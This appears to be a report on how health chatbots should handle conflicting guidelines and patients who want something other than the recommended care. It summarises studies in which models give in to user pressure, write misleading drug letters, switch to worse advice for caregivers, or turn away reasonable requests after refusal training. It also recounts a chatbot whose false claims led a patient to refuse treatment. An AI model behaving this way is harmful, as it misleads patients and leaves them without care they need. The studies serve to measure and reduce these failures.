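The Task Force grades its advice B. The Cancer Society strongly recommends starting by 45 and makes weaker recommendations about the interval and about starting earlier. The Canadian recommendations are conditional and rest on evidence the panel rated as very low certainty. The Canadian draft kept the main position of the panel's 2018 guideline. The Canadian government paused the panel's work in 2025, before the panel had issued a final version, so a chatbot's record of these recommendations should include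 the word "draft". The record's editor should also check all three bodies for newer editions.

Until 2024 the Task Force recommended routine screening only from age 50 and gave screening for women in their forties a C grade. It changed its advice partly because breast cancer rates among women in their forties rose by about 2% a year between 2015 and 2019. It was also concerned that Black women are about 40% more likely than white women to die of the disease. In the computer models it used to estimate benefit, screening 1,000 women every two years from 40 to 74 prevented about eight deaths from breast cancer over their lifetimes. Starting at 40 instead of 50 accounted for about 1.3 of these and added roughly 500 false positives, in which a woman has further tests and turns out not to have cancer.

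For every 1,000 women screened over ten years from age 40, the Canadian panel expected about 370 false positives, 55 of them leading to a biopsy. It also expected about two cases of overdiagnosis, where screening finds a cancer that would never have caused any trouble. Screening would prevent at most about one breast cancer death. The panel also reviewed research on women's preferences and concluded that many women in their forties might not think this benefit outweighs the harms.

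The Cancer Society chose 45 as the starting age for mammograms by comparing women's risk in five-year age groups. The chance of getting breast cancer within five years is about 0.6% at 40 to 44, 0.9% at 45 to 49 and 1.1% at 50 to 54, so the risk for women in their late forties is closer to that of women in their early fifties than to that of women in their early forties. The Society prefers yearly mammograms before 55 because cancers in younger women tend to grow faster, and a two-year gap gives them more time to spread.

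These estimates differ much less than the recommendations do. By the Task Force's figures, starting screening at 40 leads to about 385 extra false positives for each death prevented (500 ÷ 1.3). A woman who would readily accept a few worrying weeks for a slightly lower chance of dying would side with the Task Force, while one who dreads biopsies might side with the Canadians. Both panels would let a woman choose, and they differ mainly over what should happen if she expresses no preference.

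The panels differ in how they rate the evidence as well as in their values. The Task Force has moderate certainty of a moderate net benefit, while the Canadian panel rates the evidence as very low certainty. The trial of yearly mammograms from the age of 40 was inconclusive, so a panel that relies mainly on trials will be less confident than one that also trusts models built on the assumption that screening works about as well in younger women. A chatbot should mention this difference, but most users will find the numbers more helpful.

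For a 42-year-old American with no symptoms, a suitable reply would be:

> The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends a mammogram every two years from age 40 (grade B, 2024), but waiting a few years can also be reasonable. The American Cancer Society recommends yearly mammograms from 45 and says you can start at 40 if you want (2015). Canada's task force suggests no routine screening before 50, though women who want it can have it (2024 draft). They mostly disagree about whether the benefit is worth the false alarms. If 1,000 women start at 40 instead of 50, about one more avoids dying of breast cancer, and there are about 500 more false alarms, some of which lead to a biopsy. Has a close relative had breast or ovarian cancer, or have you ever had radiotherapy to your chest? Either could change this advice. If not, how would you feel about being called back for more tests that turn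 out to be fine?

The reply starts with the Task Force's advice because the user lives in the United States and that advice is newer than the American Cancer Society's. A Canadian should hear the Canadian advice first, along with her province's rules, since several provinces let women book a mammogram from age 40. If the user has found a lump, she needs a doctor to examine it, whatever her age. Screening advice doesn't apply to her, and giving it could delay a diagnosis.

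### When the dispute is over who counts as an authority

The three breast screening panels accept one another as competent. US vaccine policy has been different since January 2026, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) cut the number of diseases it recommends vaccinating every child against, from 17 to 11. It kept the universal recommendation for vaccines such as those against measles, polio and whooping cough, but limited others, including those against flu, rotavirus and hepatitis B, to high-risk groups or left them to individual decisions by parents and doctors. The American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for US children's doctors, continued to recommend the longer list.

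The administration argued that the United States recommended more vaccines than comparable countries, that a shorter list would help restore public trust, and that some vaccines needed better trials. Its main model was Denmark. Techdirt, a technology news site openly hostile to the change, reports that a Danish official objected to the comparison because Denmark has free health care for everyone, a population that trusts its government, and fewer serious cases of the diseases it doesn't vaccinate against.

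The Academy had similar objections, and also complained that the government had produced no new evidence that the dropped vaccines were unsafe or ineffective and had bypassed the normal process. The CDC usually acts on the advice of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, an expert panel that reviews the evidence on each vaccine in public. Techdirt found no sign that the committee had asked for the new schedule, even though Kennedy had already replaced its members.

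President Trump and Kennedy back the shorter list. The American Academy of Family Physicians and other medical societies side with the pediatricians, as do many states. The American Public Health Association joined the pediatricians in suing the government. More than a dozen states are bringing their own case, which New York and Vermont joined in October 2026, according to Viral Truths, a site that collects vaccine news.

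In March 2026 a federal court sided with the medical groups and blocked the new schedule while the case continues. Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026) explains that the court based its ruling on a law governing how agencies make decisions. The court also blocked Kennedy's appointments to the committee. The government appealed and asked for a quick hearing. The medical groups opposed this, arguing that the health department had itself stalled for months, according to Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*.

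Trump has also tried to bypass the court. Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* reports an executive order that recommends fewer vaccines for most children and asks parents and doctors to space out the rest. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that in August the administration was working to implement the order. Trump has publicly blamed childhood vaccines for a rise in autism, but Seitz and Armour report that Kennedy's own research has yet to find evidence of a link.

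At the appeal hearing on 6 October, a government lawyer argued that the order was preventing the committee from meeting, because a court might block any new members too. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*, reports that the government wants the block on appointments lifted so Kennedy can rebuild the committee. The judges also had doubts about the order, and one could not tell what legal authority it rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. The appointments could therefore be restored even if the schedule stays blocked.

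*Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that many pediatricians say they can no longer send families to the CDC for information, and some now write their own. Parents' decisions have changed too. The share of newborns vaccinated against hepatitis B fell from 79.8% in 2022 to 65.6% in June 2026, according to a *New England Journal of Medicine* study described in Raw Story's *'Scary' development involving newborns sparks alarm amid RFK Jr.'s vaccine chaos* (2026). The January schedule can't explain the whole decline, because the study period begins more than three years earlier.

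### What chatbots say about the dispute

America.gov, a US government chatbot launched on 29 September 2026, draws on more than 29,000 official sources and uses Google's technology, according to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026). The chatbot promises "simple answers only from official government sources". On launch day, Kennedy said AI could give patients a better-informed second opinion than any doctor in the country.

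Gounder, a doctor and epidemiologist who reports for CBS News, asked the America.gov chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics (*I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*). Gounder found that it answered some correctly and others incorrectly. Its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC.

One would expect mixed results from this design. Most of the CDC's published material predates the current dispute and reflects decades of research. But in November 2025 the agency changed a webpage to assert that vaccines may cause autism, a claim that KFF Health News describes as false. A chatbot that may use only official sources cannot correct them, so it could quote the right page accurately and still misinform a parent.

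Gounder's test also came within a day of America.gov's launch, and the chatbot changed quickly. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it at first contradicted Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election, but then stopped answering some political questions. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) found that some users got answers while others got refusals. These questions were about politics rather than health, and the reason for the change is unclear, but the chatbot may not give Gounder the same 37 answers today.

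Researchers don't seem to have run a comparable test of other chatbots on the disputed vaccines. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) describes a University of Pennsylvania research centre's test of whether ChatGPT would give evidence-based answers or support scepticism about vaccines. The CDC and the Academy both recommend the measles vaccine for every child, so a chatbot could answer every measles question perfectly and still handle the disagreement over rotavirus badly.

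### Four possible rules

A developer who wants a simple rule for these conflicts has four obvious candidates. Applied to the same two questions from American users, they give these answers:

| Rule | Mammogram at 42 | Rotavirus vaccine for a baby |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the national authority | Start now, every two years | Unclear, because a court has blocked the CDC's newest schedule |
| Follow the majority of bodies | Start at 40 if counting US bodies, but probably 50 if counting countries | Yes if counting US medical societies, mixed if counting wealthy countries |
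| Follow the best-documented method | No clear winner | Yes |
| Present all sides | Three options | Two schedules, apparently equal |

Following the national authority would be a good rule in most countries and for most questions. National advice takes account of local diseases and the local health system, and it often determines what insurers pay for. Citizens can also hold a government to account in ways they can't with a chatbot company.

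This rule offers no protection when the authority is wrong. A chatbot following it would have started telling parents that vaccines may cause autism as soon as the CDC changed its page. The CDC's name could also make the error spread further. KFF's *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026) describes research suggesting that people are more willing to share false claims attributed to authoritative sources, and that they may place more trust in conversational AI. The rule can also fail to give any answer. In autumn 2026, "the official US schedule" could have meant the schedule the court had blocked, the one that schedule had replaced, or the one in the president's order.

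A majority of guideline bodies is harder for one politician to control than a single body, and following the majority works well if the bodies judge the evidence independently. Suppose five bodies each have a 70% chance of being right. If they decide independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If four of them copy the fifth, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, although the vote will look unanimous. Real guideline bodies fall in between, because they read the same trials and often share members.

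Somebody also has to decide which bodies count towards the majority. Most of the main US bodies support mammograms from 40, while many national screening programmes elsewhere start at 50. The same problem arises in the vaccine dispute. The administration defended its shorter list by comparing the United States with other countries, which is an argument from the majority, but its opponents can point to a majority of US medical societies. A chatbot told to follow the majority could support either side, depending on which bodies its developer had told it to count.

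How well a body documents its method is a better criterion, because anyone can check it and a developer can apply it before knowing which answer it favours. It works well in the vaccine dispute. Most vaccines on the Academy's list were added after public evidence reviews by the CDC's committee, before Kennedy replaced its members, whereas the January schedule did not go through that process.

But the rule can't settle the mammogram question, since both task forces explain their methods at length and neither is obviously careless. It also favours organisations that can afford methodologists, and it may keep a chatbot following a thorough guideline after a new trial has made it outdated. A developer also has to apply the rule to both sides. Kennedy has accused the Academy of favouring vaccine makers that donate to it, so an appraiser should look at how the Academy manages that conflict of interest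 as well as how the CDC reached its decision. If the Academy's recommendations match what the committee concluded independently, the donations are a weaker reason to doubt them.

Presenting all sides is nearly right for mammograms, since the user's values should decide, but it produces false balance for vaccines. A parent who hears that "the CDC and pediatricians disagree about whether your baby needs this vaccine" may reasonably conclude that the science is uncertain, even though the disagreement didn't begin with a new finding about the vaccine. Presenting all sides can still look like the safest choice for a company, because the company never has to say that anyone is wrong.

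Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents tend to avoid both extremes. Anthropic allows Claude to disagree with official bodies when the evidence justifies it, and OpenAI wants contested views to get attention in proportion to their support.

### A procedure for conflicting advice

No single rule handles both examples, so the chatbot should first identify why the guideline bodies disagree and then choose the rule that fits that cause. The following procedure is an untested proposal.

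1. Deal with anything urgent, such as a lump, a fever in a newborn or a vaccine with an age limit.
2. Check that each recommendation applies to this person and is still in force. Discard any that the issuing body has replaced, and note any that a court has blocked. Many apparent conflicts end here, because one recommendation was for a different age group or country.
3. Look up the cause of the disagreement in the stored records. If the editors haven't recorded one, say that the reason is unclear. The chatbot shouldn't guess at a panel's motives.
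4. Choose the response that fits the cause, using the table below.
5. Tell the user what the bodies agree on, then name each body, the year of its advice and the cause of the disagreement in a sentence. Give the benefits and harms in absolute numbers.
6. Explain what the user can do next, including any difference in cost or access that the disagreement creates.

| Cause | Response |
|---|---|
| One body hasn't assessed newer evidence | Lead with the newer assessment and explain that the older advice came before it |
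| The bodies weigh benefits and harms differently | Lead with the advice for the user's country, say that the other choice is reasonable, and ask what matters to the user |
| The advice is for different populations or budgets | Use the advice for the user's country and mention other options the user could get |
| A panel has a serious conflict of interest or no clear method | Lead with the better-documented guideline and state the concern briefly |
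| A body has abandoned its own process or contradicts good evidence | Say what the evidence supports, report the body's position and its legal status, and don't present the two as equal |

The editor who maintains the records should decide why the guideline bodies disagree, and a second person should check that decision. If the model decided during the conversation, two parents could get different accounts of the same dispute. Models also did poorly at telling conflicting recommendations apart in ConflictMedQA, a test of contradictory advice.

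The last row of the table gives the company the most power, and an editor who disliked a government could abuse it to dismiss any official advice. To limit this, the company should publish the conditions for using that row in advance. The row might apply only when the body skipped its usual evidence review and cited no new evidence on the treatment's benefits or harms. The January vaccine schedule meets both conditions. Some researchers strongly disagreed with the Task Force's 2024 change on mammograms, but it meets neither condition. If the CDC later removed a vaccine after a proper review found a new side effect, the chatbot should report that as a real change in the evidence, whoever was health secretary.

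Critics of such a rule could object that private companies have no business overruling a government health agency. The objection is serious because voters can remove a government but have no say over OpenAI or Google. But a company whose chatbot repeats the agency's claim is also making a choice, and the parent would bear the consequences. The chatbot can respect the agency's legal role by always reporting its position accurately, including on matters such as school requirements, without endorsing a claim that the evidence contradicts.

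Suppose an American parent asks whether a healthy two-month-old needs the rotavirus vaccine, having read that the CDC no longer recommends it for everyone. The procedure would lead to a reply like this:

> Yes, the evidence supports giving the rotavirus vaccine. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends it for all healthy babies. In January 2026 the CDC made it a decision for parents and doctors instead. The CDC's main argument was that other countries recommend fewer vaccines, and it didn't point to new evidence that this one is unsafe or doesn't work. A federal court blocked the change in March, and the government appealed. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea, and before the vaccine it put more than 50,000 young American children in hospital each year. The vaccine has a rare but serious risk, a type of bowel blockage that affects between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000 vaccinated babies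 and needs emergency treatment. Babies have to get the first dose before they are 15 weeks old, so it's worth calling your doctor this week. Has your baby ever had a bowel blockage or a problem with the immune system?

The parent learns that the guideline bodies disagree, why they disagree, and why this shouldn't delay the vaccine. The reply also mentions the harm, because leaving it out would give a sceptical parent a good reason to distrust the rest of the reply.

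If the same parent asks whether vaccines cause autism, the chatbot should not treat this as a disagreement between guideline bodies. A Danish study of more than 650,000 children found that autism was no more common among those who received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine than among those who did not. The chatbot should answer that large studies have looked for a link and not found one. If the parent mentions the CDC's webpage, the chatbot should confirm what the page says and explain that the research doesn't support it.

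## What the chatbot should do when the patient wants something else

Even when guideline bodies agree on a recommendation, the patient may want something else. Such requests fall into four kinds, and the chatbot should handle each differently.

| Request | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Declining a strongly recommended treatment | A woman planning a pregnancy doesn't want to take folate | Look for a misunderstanding, recommend the treatment once, then accept her answer |
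| Choosing differently under a conditional recommendation | A woman declines chemotherapy after surgery for early breast cancer | Treat it as an ordinary choice and help her check that it fits her priorities |
| Asking for care that guidelines advise against | A man with a cold wants antibiotics | Explain why they won't help and offer something that might |
| Asking for help with something dangerous | Someone in pain wants to take full doses of two products that both contain paracetamol | Decline to help with that, and deal with the pain |

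The strength of a recommendation affects how likely a refusal is to come from a misunderstanding. Suppose 20 of every 100 users have misunderstood something important, and half of those 20 decline the treatment. If the recommendation is strong, perhaps 5% of the other 80 also decline, so 10 of the 14 refusals come from a misunderstanding. If it is conditional, perhaps 40% of the 80 decline, so only 10 of the 42 refusals do. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a chatbot should ask more questions about a refusal of folate than about a refusal of chemotherapy, without assuming that anyone who refuses folate is confused.

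### Consent and refusal

Informed consent means that a patient agrees to treatment after learning what it involves, including its risks and the alternatives. Informed refusal means that a patient declines treatment after learning the same things, as well as what could happen without it. The UK Supreme Court's decision in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) is a leading legal account of what doctors must tell patients.

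Nadine Montgomery, who was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, gave birth in Scotland in 1999. Diabetic mothers had a 9% to 10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis. Her obstetrician didn't mention this because she thought the risk of serious injury to the baby was very small, and that most women who knew about the problem would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulder got stuck, he was deprived of oxygen during the 12 minutes it took to free him, and he developed cerebral palsy. A planned caesarean would have prevented the injury.

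The lower courts had asked whether a responsible body of doctors would also have kept quiet. The Supreme Court rejected that test and ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. Probability alone doesn't determine whether a risk is material. For example, a small risk of losing sight in one eye matters more to someone who is already blind in the other.

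The judgment is about health professionals, but a chatbot can use the same test to decide what to mention. If a user has told the chatbot that they are a pianist, it should mention numbness in the hands as a rare side effect, even if it would leave this out for most people.

An adult of sound mind may decide "which, if any, of the available forms of treatment to undergo". Patients can therefore refuse treatment, but their choice is limited to what is available, so they have no right to demand one that doctors consider useless.

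The court allowed doctors to withhold information that would seriously harm a patient's health, but not information that might merely lead the patient to make a choice the doctor considers unwise. Patients can also decline to hear about risks. Under guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, a doctor may recommend an option but must not pressure the patient to accept it.

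Critics of this approach say appointments are too short for such conversations. The court replied that a legal duty makes hurried doctors pause. A chatbot has plenty of time, so it is more likely to err by bombarding people with technical information they can't use, which the court also warned against.

### What decision aids achieve

Shared decision-making combines evidence from the clinician with what matters to the patient. Decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that support this by setting out the options, with the benefits and harms of each, and helping people work out their priorities. A Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), pooled 209 trials with 107,698 participants to compare the aids with usual care.

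| Outcome | Effect of decision aids | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Making an informed choice that fits one's values | 1.75 times as likely | Moderate |
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 28% less likely | High |
| Regret about the decision | No difference | High |

If 40 in 100 people would normally make an informed choice that fits their values, a decision aid would raise that to about 70. Using one during an appointment added only a minute and a half. The reviewers still wanted more research on whether people stick with their choices.

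A chatbot could do much of what a decision aid does and adapt the content to the user. But developers of decision aids prepare their content in advance, whereas a chatbot writes its own during the conversation and may change it when the user objects. The trials are therefore indirect evidence for chatbots. The aids are most useful for conditional recommendations. The *World Allergy Organization-McMaster University Guidelines for Allergic Disease Prevention (GLAD-P)* advise that people probably don't need a formal aid when a recommendation is strong.

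### How easily models give in

Shared decision-making fails if the chatbot changes its account of the evidence to suit the user. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025), published in npj Digital Medicine, tested for this using 50 drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name. The researchers asked five models for a persuasive letter telling people that the brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic instead. The request made no sense because the two are the same drug, and earlier tests had shown that the models could identify them as the same.

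GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter every time. Llama-3-8B wrote it 47 times out of 50. Llama-3-70B did best but refused only 21 times. A patient who doesn't know that Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen could make a similar request by asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol.

Two additions to the prompt helped. One told the model it could refuse, and the other told it to first recall how the two names were related. With both, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and explained the error in 47 of 50 cases, while GPT-4o-mini refused in 31.

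Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the smaller models on 300 examples of good refusals. On cancer drugs that weren't in the training set, GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12% to 100%, though it gave the right reason in only 79% of cases. The training carried over to other subjects, such as writers and their pen names, and hardly affected scores on general tests. But one tuned model complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and the other with only 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a good balance. Twenty requests is a small test, but a health chatbot that turned away a quarter or more of reasonable questions would be hard to use.

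These models are now old, and each had to handle only one message. Several studies from 2026 had users push back over several turns. Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, wrote 600 conversations in which a user presses an unsafe belief five times, and ran them on 20 models. The share of replies that agreed with the unsafe belief changed as follows:

| User's message | Unsafe agreement |
|---|---|
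| First question | 5.9% |
| Cites personal experience | 58.5% |
| Cites friends or family | 39.0% |
| Cites an article, video or post | 73.4% |
| Demands agreement | 75.7% |

Almost half of the replies in the middle were too vague to classify, so the dip there isn't a recovery. The figures may also be somewhat high, because the user's messages followed a fixed script regardless of how well the model answered, and replies that gave warnings but still supported the belief counted as unsafe. Even so, the most resistant model, GPT-5.4-Mini, agreed at least once in half of its conversations. Models did worst when users played down symptoms that needed medical care, which is where giving in can do the most harm.

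Models differ widely in how often they give in to patients, and the same model can do well in one test and badly in another. In *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), simulated emergency patients spent ten exchanges demanding a brain scan for a migraine, antibiotics for viral sinusitis or opioids for back pain. The models' instructions included the relevant guideline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never gave in, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave in 36% of the time and Mistral Medium 3.1 always did. Across all 19 models, patients demanding the scan got it in 44% of conversations, compared with 38% for antibiotics and 27% for opioids. It made little difference whether patients expressed fear, told anecdotes or cited supposed studies.

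In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found almost the reverse ranking when they challenged models' diagnoses. After four challenges, Gemini 2.5 Flash had kept 94% of its diagnoses and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 16%. This may be because Peng and colleagues' models could point to a guideline, while these models had only their own earlier opinion. The test also counted every change as giving in, including sensible corrections of wrong diagnoses. But on a second set of questions with known answers, most models dropped correct answers more readily than incorrect ones.

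Giving a chatbot the right answer helps less when the user objects after it has already answered. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), Ping, Çarık and colleagues ran 1.2 million trials on five models. For half of the trials, they put the verified answer in the system prompt. When the user's first message contained a false claim, supplying the answer cut the rate of giving in from 3.7% to 1.3%. When the user made the claim after the model had answered correctly, the rate fell only from 7.8% to 6.3%. Models also gave in more often to users who claimed to be doctors (9.0%) than to laypeople (5.1%). These rates are far below Joy and Farhan's, probably in part because each user objected only once. Storing the right recommendation therefore helps but doesn't ensure that the chatbot will keep to it when a user objects.

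Newer models still have the problem, though less severely. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), simulated patients insisted on a wrong diagnosis without giving any new symptoms. Nine models adopted it 23% of the time on average. When the wrong diagnosis was close to the right one, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 11% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 16%. However, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 42% of those conversations, often to a diagnosis that neither it nor the patient had suggested.

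Telling a model not to be sycophantic helps only partly. In Joy and Farhan's tests, it reduced unsafe agreement from 58% to 44%. Kim and colleagues noticed that models that kept their position tended to acknowledge the user's concern with "Yes, but...", while those that gave in tended to answer "Yes, and...". They didn't test whether training a model to answer "Yes, but..." would help, though this pattern is easy to write into a rule.

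### The opposite failure

A chatbot can also acknowledge a patient's values without changing its advice much. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, gave four models two patient cases and added statements such as a preference for quality of life over length of life. The models always said they had taken the patient's values into account, but their advice moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale from conservative to aggressive treatment. For one model, it moved in the expected direction only 62.5% of the time. Asking the model to list the patient's values first didn't help.

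This was a small pilot, and the models rated their own advice. A small shift can also be correct, because a preference shouldn't much change a recommendation that nearly every informed patient would accept. Before the patient stated any preference, GPT-5.2's advice scored 3.5 for aggressiveness and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scored 2.0, so patients who said nothing about their values could have received quite different advice from the two models.

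### A procedure for divergent requests

The chatbot has to give the same facts whatever the patient wants, and let the patient choose. Nobody has tested these six steps together, but each addresses a problem described above.

1. **Find out what the person wants and why.** "I don't want a statin" could mean fear of side effects, the cost, or a dislike of pills, and each needs a different answer. If there may be an emergency, deal with that first.
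2. **Correct factual errors.** Do this before discussing preferences, because a refusal based on a false belief isn't informed.
3. **State the recommendation and its main reason once.** Name the body and say how strong its advice is. Repeating it in every reply becomes pressure.
4. **Give the consequences of each option.** Include doing nothing, use absolute numbers, and mention any risk that would matter to this person.
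5. **Help carry out a lawful, informed choice more safely.** Suggest monitoring, alternatives and warning signs. Don't make this help conditional on the user agreeing.
6. **Name the limits.** Say what the chatbot can't do, such as examine someone or prescribe, and what it won't do, such as explain how to take a dangerous dose.

When the user pushes back, the chatbot should check whether the new message adds a relevant fact or a preference. "My father had a heart attack at 45" is a fact that may change which recommendation applies. "I hate taking pills" is a preference, which may change the right choice but not the evidence. "Everyone I know stopped theirs" is neither, so the chatbot can put its answer more kindly but shouldn't change it.

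### Refusing a statin

In the earlier statin example, the chatbot told a 60-year-old smoker that the Task Force recommends the drug for him, gave the expected benefit and asked what worried him. Suppose he answers that he won't take it because it ruined his brother's muscles. He has already heard the recommendation, and some informed people would decline it, so the chatbot deals with his reason:

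> It's your decision, and your brother's experience is a good reason to ask about muscle pain. In trials, though, muscle pain was no more common on a statin than on a placebo. If you tried one and had pain, your doctor could change the dose or the drug. Is muscle pain your main concern, or is there something else?

He answers that he has thought about it and doesn't want to take a pill every day for the rest of his life. He now has the facts, so the chatbot stops recommending the drug:

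> That's a reasonable choice, and you can change your mind later. Your doctor should know, so they don't assume you're taking it. Stopping smoking would also lower your risk, and I can help you plan that if you like. It's worth having your blood pressure checked regularly too. If you ever get chest pain or pressure that doesn't go away, you need to call an ambulance.

A chatbot would be pressuring the patient if it replied "Are you sure?" and flattering him with a claim it hadn't checked if it replied "You're right, statins are overprescribed."

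### Wanting antibiotics for a cold

A woman has had a cold for four days. She has some amoxicillin left from last winter and asks how much to take. Here the chatbot should be firmer, because antibiotics don't work against the viruses that cause colds. Unnecessary use also helps bacteria become resistant, which harms other people:

> It's better not to take the amoxicillin. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics don't work on viruses, so it wouldn't help you recover sooner. It could give you diarrhoea or a rash, and using antibiotics when they can't help makes later infections harder to treat. Which symptom is bothering you most? A pharmacist can suggest something for it that suits you. A doctor should see you if you're still ill after ten days, if you get worse after starting to improve, or if your symptoms are severe. Trouble breathing needs urgent help.

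The ten-day limit and the warning about getting worse come from the sinusitis guideline that Peng and colleagues used, which reserves antibiotics for probable bacterial infections. The woman replies that her last doctor always prescribed them and she was better within two days. A "Yes, but..." answer would be:

> I can see why you'd want them again. But most colds clear up on their own in about a week, so you may well have been about to recover anyway. Nothing you've told me so far suggests a bacterial infection, so my advice is the same. Do you have a high fever, bad pain in your face or ear, or a condition that weakens your immune system? Any of those would be a good reason to see a doctor.

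The chatbot withholds the dose but explains why, and its last question gives her a fair way to change its answer. If she did have a weakened immune system, the chatbot would direct her towards a doctor because of that new fact.

### Stopping an antidepressant abruptly

A man who has taken sertraline for two years writes that he feels fine and is throwing the tablets away tonight. Stopping is a lawful choice that many people make. The danger lies mainly in how he plans to do it:

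> You can decide to come off sertraline, but it's safer to do it gradually. Stopping suddenly can cause dizziness, nausea, anxiety, poor sleep or feelings like small electric shocks, and your depression could come back. Guidelines advise lowering the dose in steps, often over weeks or months. Unless you've had a bad reaction to it, it's best to keep taking your usual dose until you've asked your doctor or pharmacist for a plan. Has something happened that makes you want to stop tonight? If you're having any thoughts of harming yourself, please call a crisis line or the emergency services now.

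The reason could change the advice. If he has become unusually energetic and hardly sleeps, he may be having a manic episode and needs medical help the same day. If the drug has ruined his sex life, a doctor may be able to offer a different drug.

Suppose he says he stopped three days ago and won't start again. Refusing to talk about it further would leave him to manage alone. The chatbot should tell him which symptoms to expect, advise him not to drive if he is dizzy, suggest he ask someone close to him to watch for changes in his mood, and encourage him to call his doctor. It shouldn't invent a schedule for reducing the dose, because the right steps depend on the drug, the dose and how he reacted to earlier changes.

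### When the decision is for a child

Parents usually make medical decisions for young children, but they are expected to act in the child's interests, and a court can overrule them. The chatbot should therefore give a parent's preference about a child's treatment less weight than an adult's preference about their own. It can still take the parent's difficulties seriously, since a treatment the family can't manage won't help the child.

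Current models don't seem to make this distinction. For *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) built 450 cases in which someone seeks advice for a child, an older parent or an animal. When caregivers asked for a worse option, models that had first given good advice switched to poor advice 10 to 51 percentage points more often than in ordinary follow-up conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 had switched in 70% of cases by the fifth turn, compared with about 19% when the caregiver stated no preference. In one conversation, it listed the objections to giving acid-suppressing medicine to a baby who was spitting up, but still offered the unnecessary medicine. Stating objections doesn't protect the patient if the model then provides what the user asked for.

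In 112 cases about older people, the researchers also had either the patient or an adult child ask for the same worse option. Overall, who asked made no clear difference. Language models wrote and judged the cases, but two medical trainees who reviewed a sample of 60 conversations also saw more switching when the caregiver wanted the worse option.

When the patient is a child, the chatbot should also ask what the child wants, if the child is old enough to say. It should be more willing to repeat a warning when refusal could cause serious harm, and should tell the parent plainly when the child needs care that day. If a parent wants to treat a feverish newborn at home, the chatbot should say "take your baby to hospital now", however many times the parent objects.

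Teenagers may also ask for themselves. In England, people under 16 can consent to treatment if they understand it well enough. The rules differ between countries, so a chatbot should check local law before telling a teenager what they can agree to. It should encourage them to involve an adult they trust, without assuming that adult is a parent, because the parent may be the problem.

### When the user may lack capacity

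Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults have it. They lack it only if a condition affecting the mind or brain prevents them from understanding the relevant information, remembering it long enough to decide, weighing it up or communicating a choice. An unwise decision doesn't prove a lack of capacity. Someone may also be able to choose a painkiller but not decide about surgery.

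A chatbot can't assess capacity from text, but it can notice signs that capacity may be impaired, such as a user who contradicts themselves from one message to the next or says that they are very drunk. It should then use shorter sentences, ask the user to explain the choice in their own words, and suggest putting off anything that can wait. Sudden confusion needs emergency help because it can be a symptom of a stroke or a serious infection. Disagreement with a guideline is not a sign of impaired capacity. A chatbot that treated it as one would repeat the abuse that the UK Supreme Court warned against, in which doctors withhold information to prevent a choice they dislike.

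If an adult child asks on behalf of a parent with dementia, the chatbot should ask what the parent says now, what they wanted in the past, and whether anyone has legal authority to decide. Mishra and colleagues found that their models often did not ask these questions. They cite American Medical Association guidance that puts the patient's known wishes or best interests ahead of the preferences of the person deciding for them.

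### Deference or steering

One argument for deferring to patients is that they live with the result. A guideline panel can estimate how many heart attacks a drug prevents, but it can't know how much a particular man hates taking pills. Experts also make mistakes, and trials have overturned many treatments that doctors once confidently recommended. A patient who feels lectured may also stop asking the chatbot and get worse advice elsewhere.

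The best reply is that people often choose on the basis of false information, sometimes from a chatbot. Manoranjan and colleagues describe an elderly man with leukaemia whose chatbot wrongly convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his doctor's treatment would make it worse. He refused treatment, even after two researchers whose study the chatbot had cited contradicted the chatbot. By the time he relented it was too late, and he died of the cancer. His refusal was based on the chatbot's own mistake, so merely respecting it would have left that mistake uncorrected.

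The case for firmer steering is that a good recommendation draws on far more experience than any patient has, and that many people want to be told what to do. When a recommendation is strong, nearly everyone who understood the evidence would accept it anyway. A little persistence from the chatbot could save lives, even if it annoys some patients.

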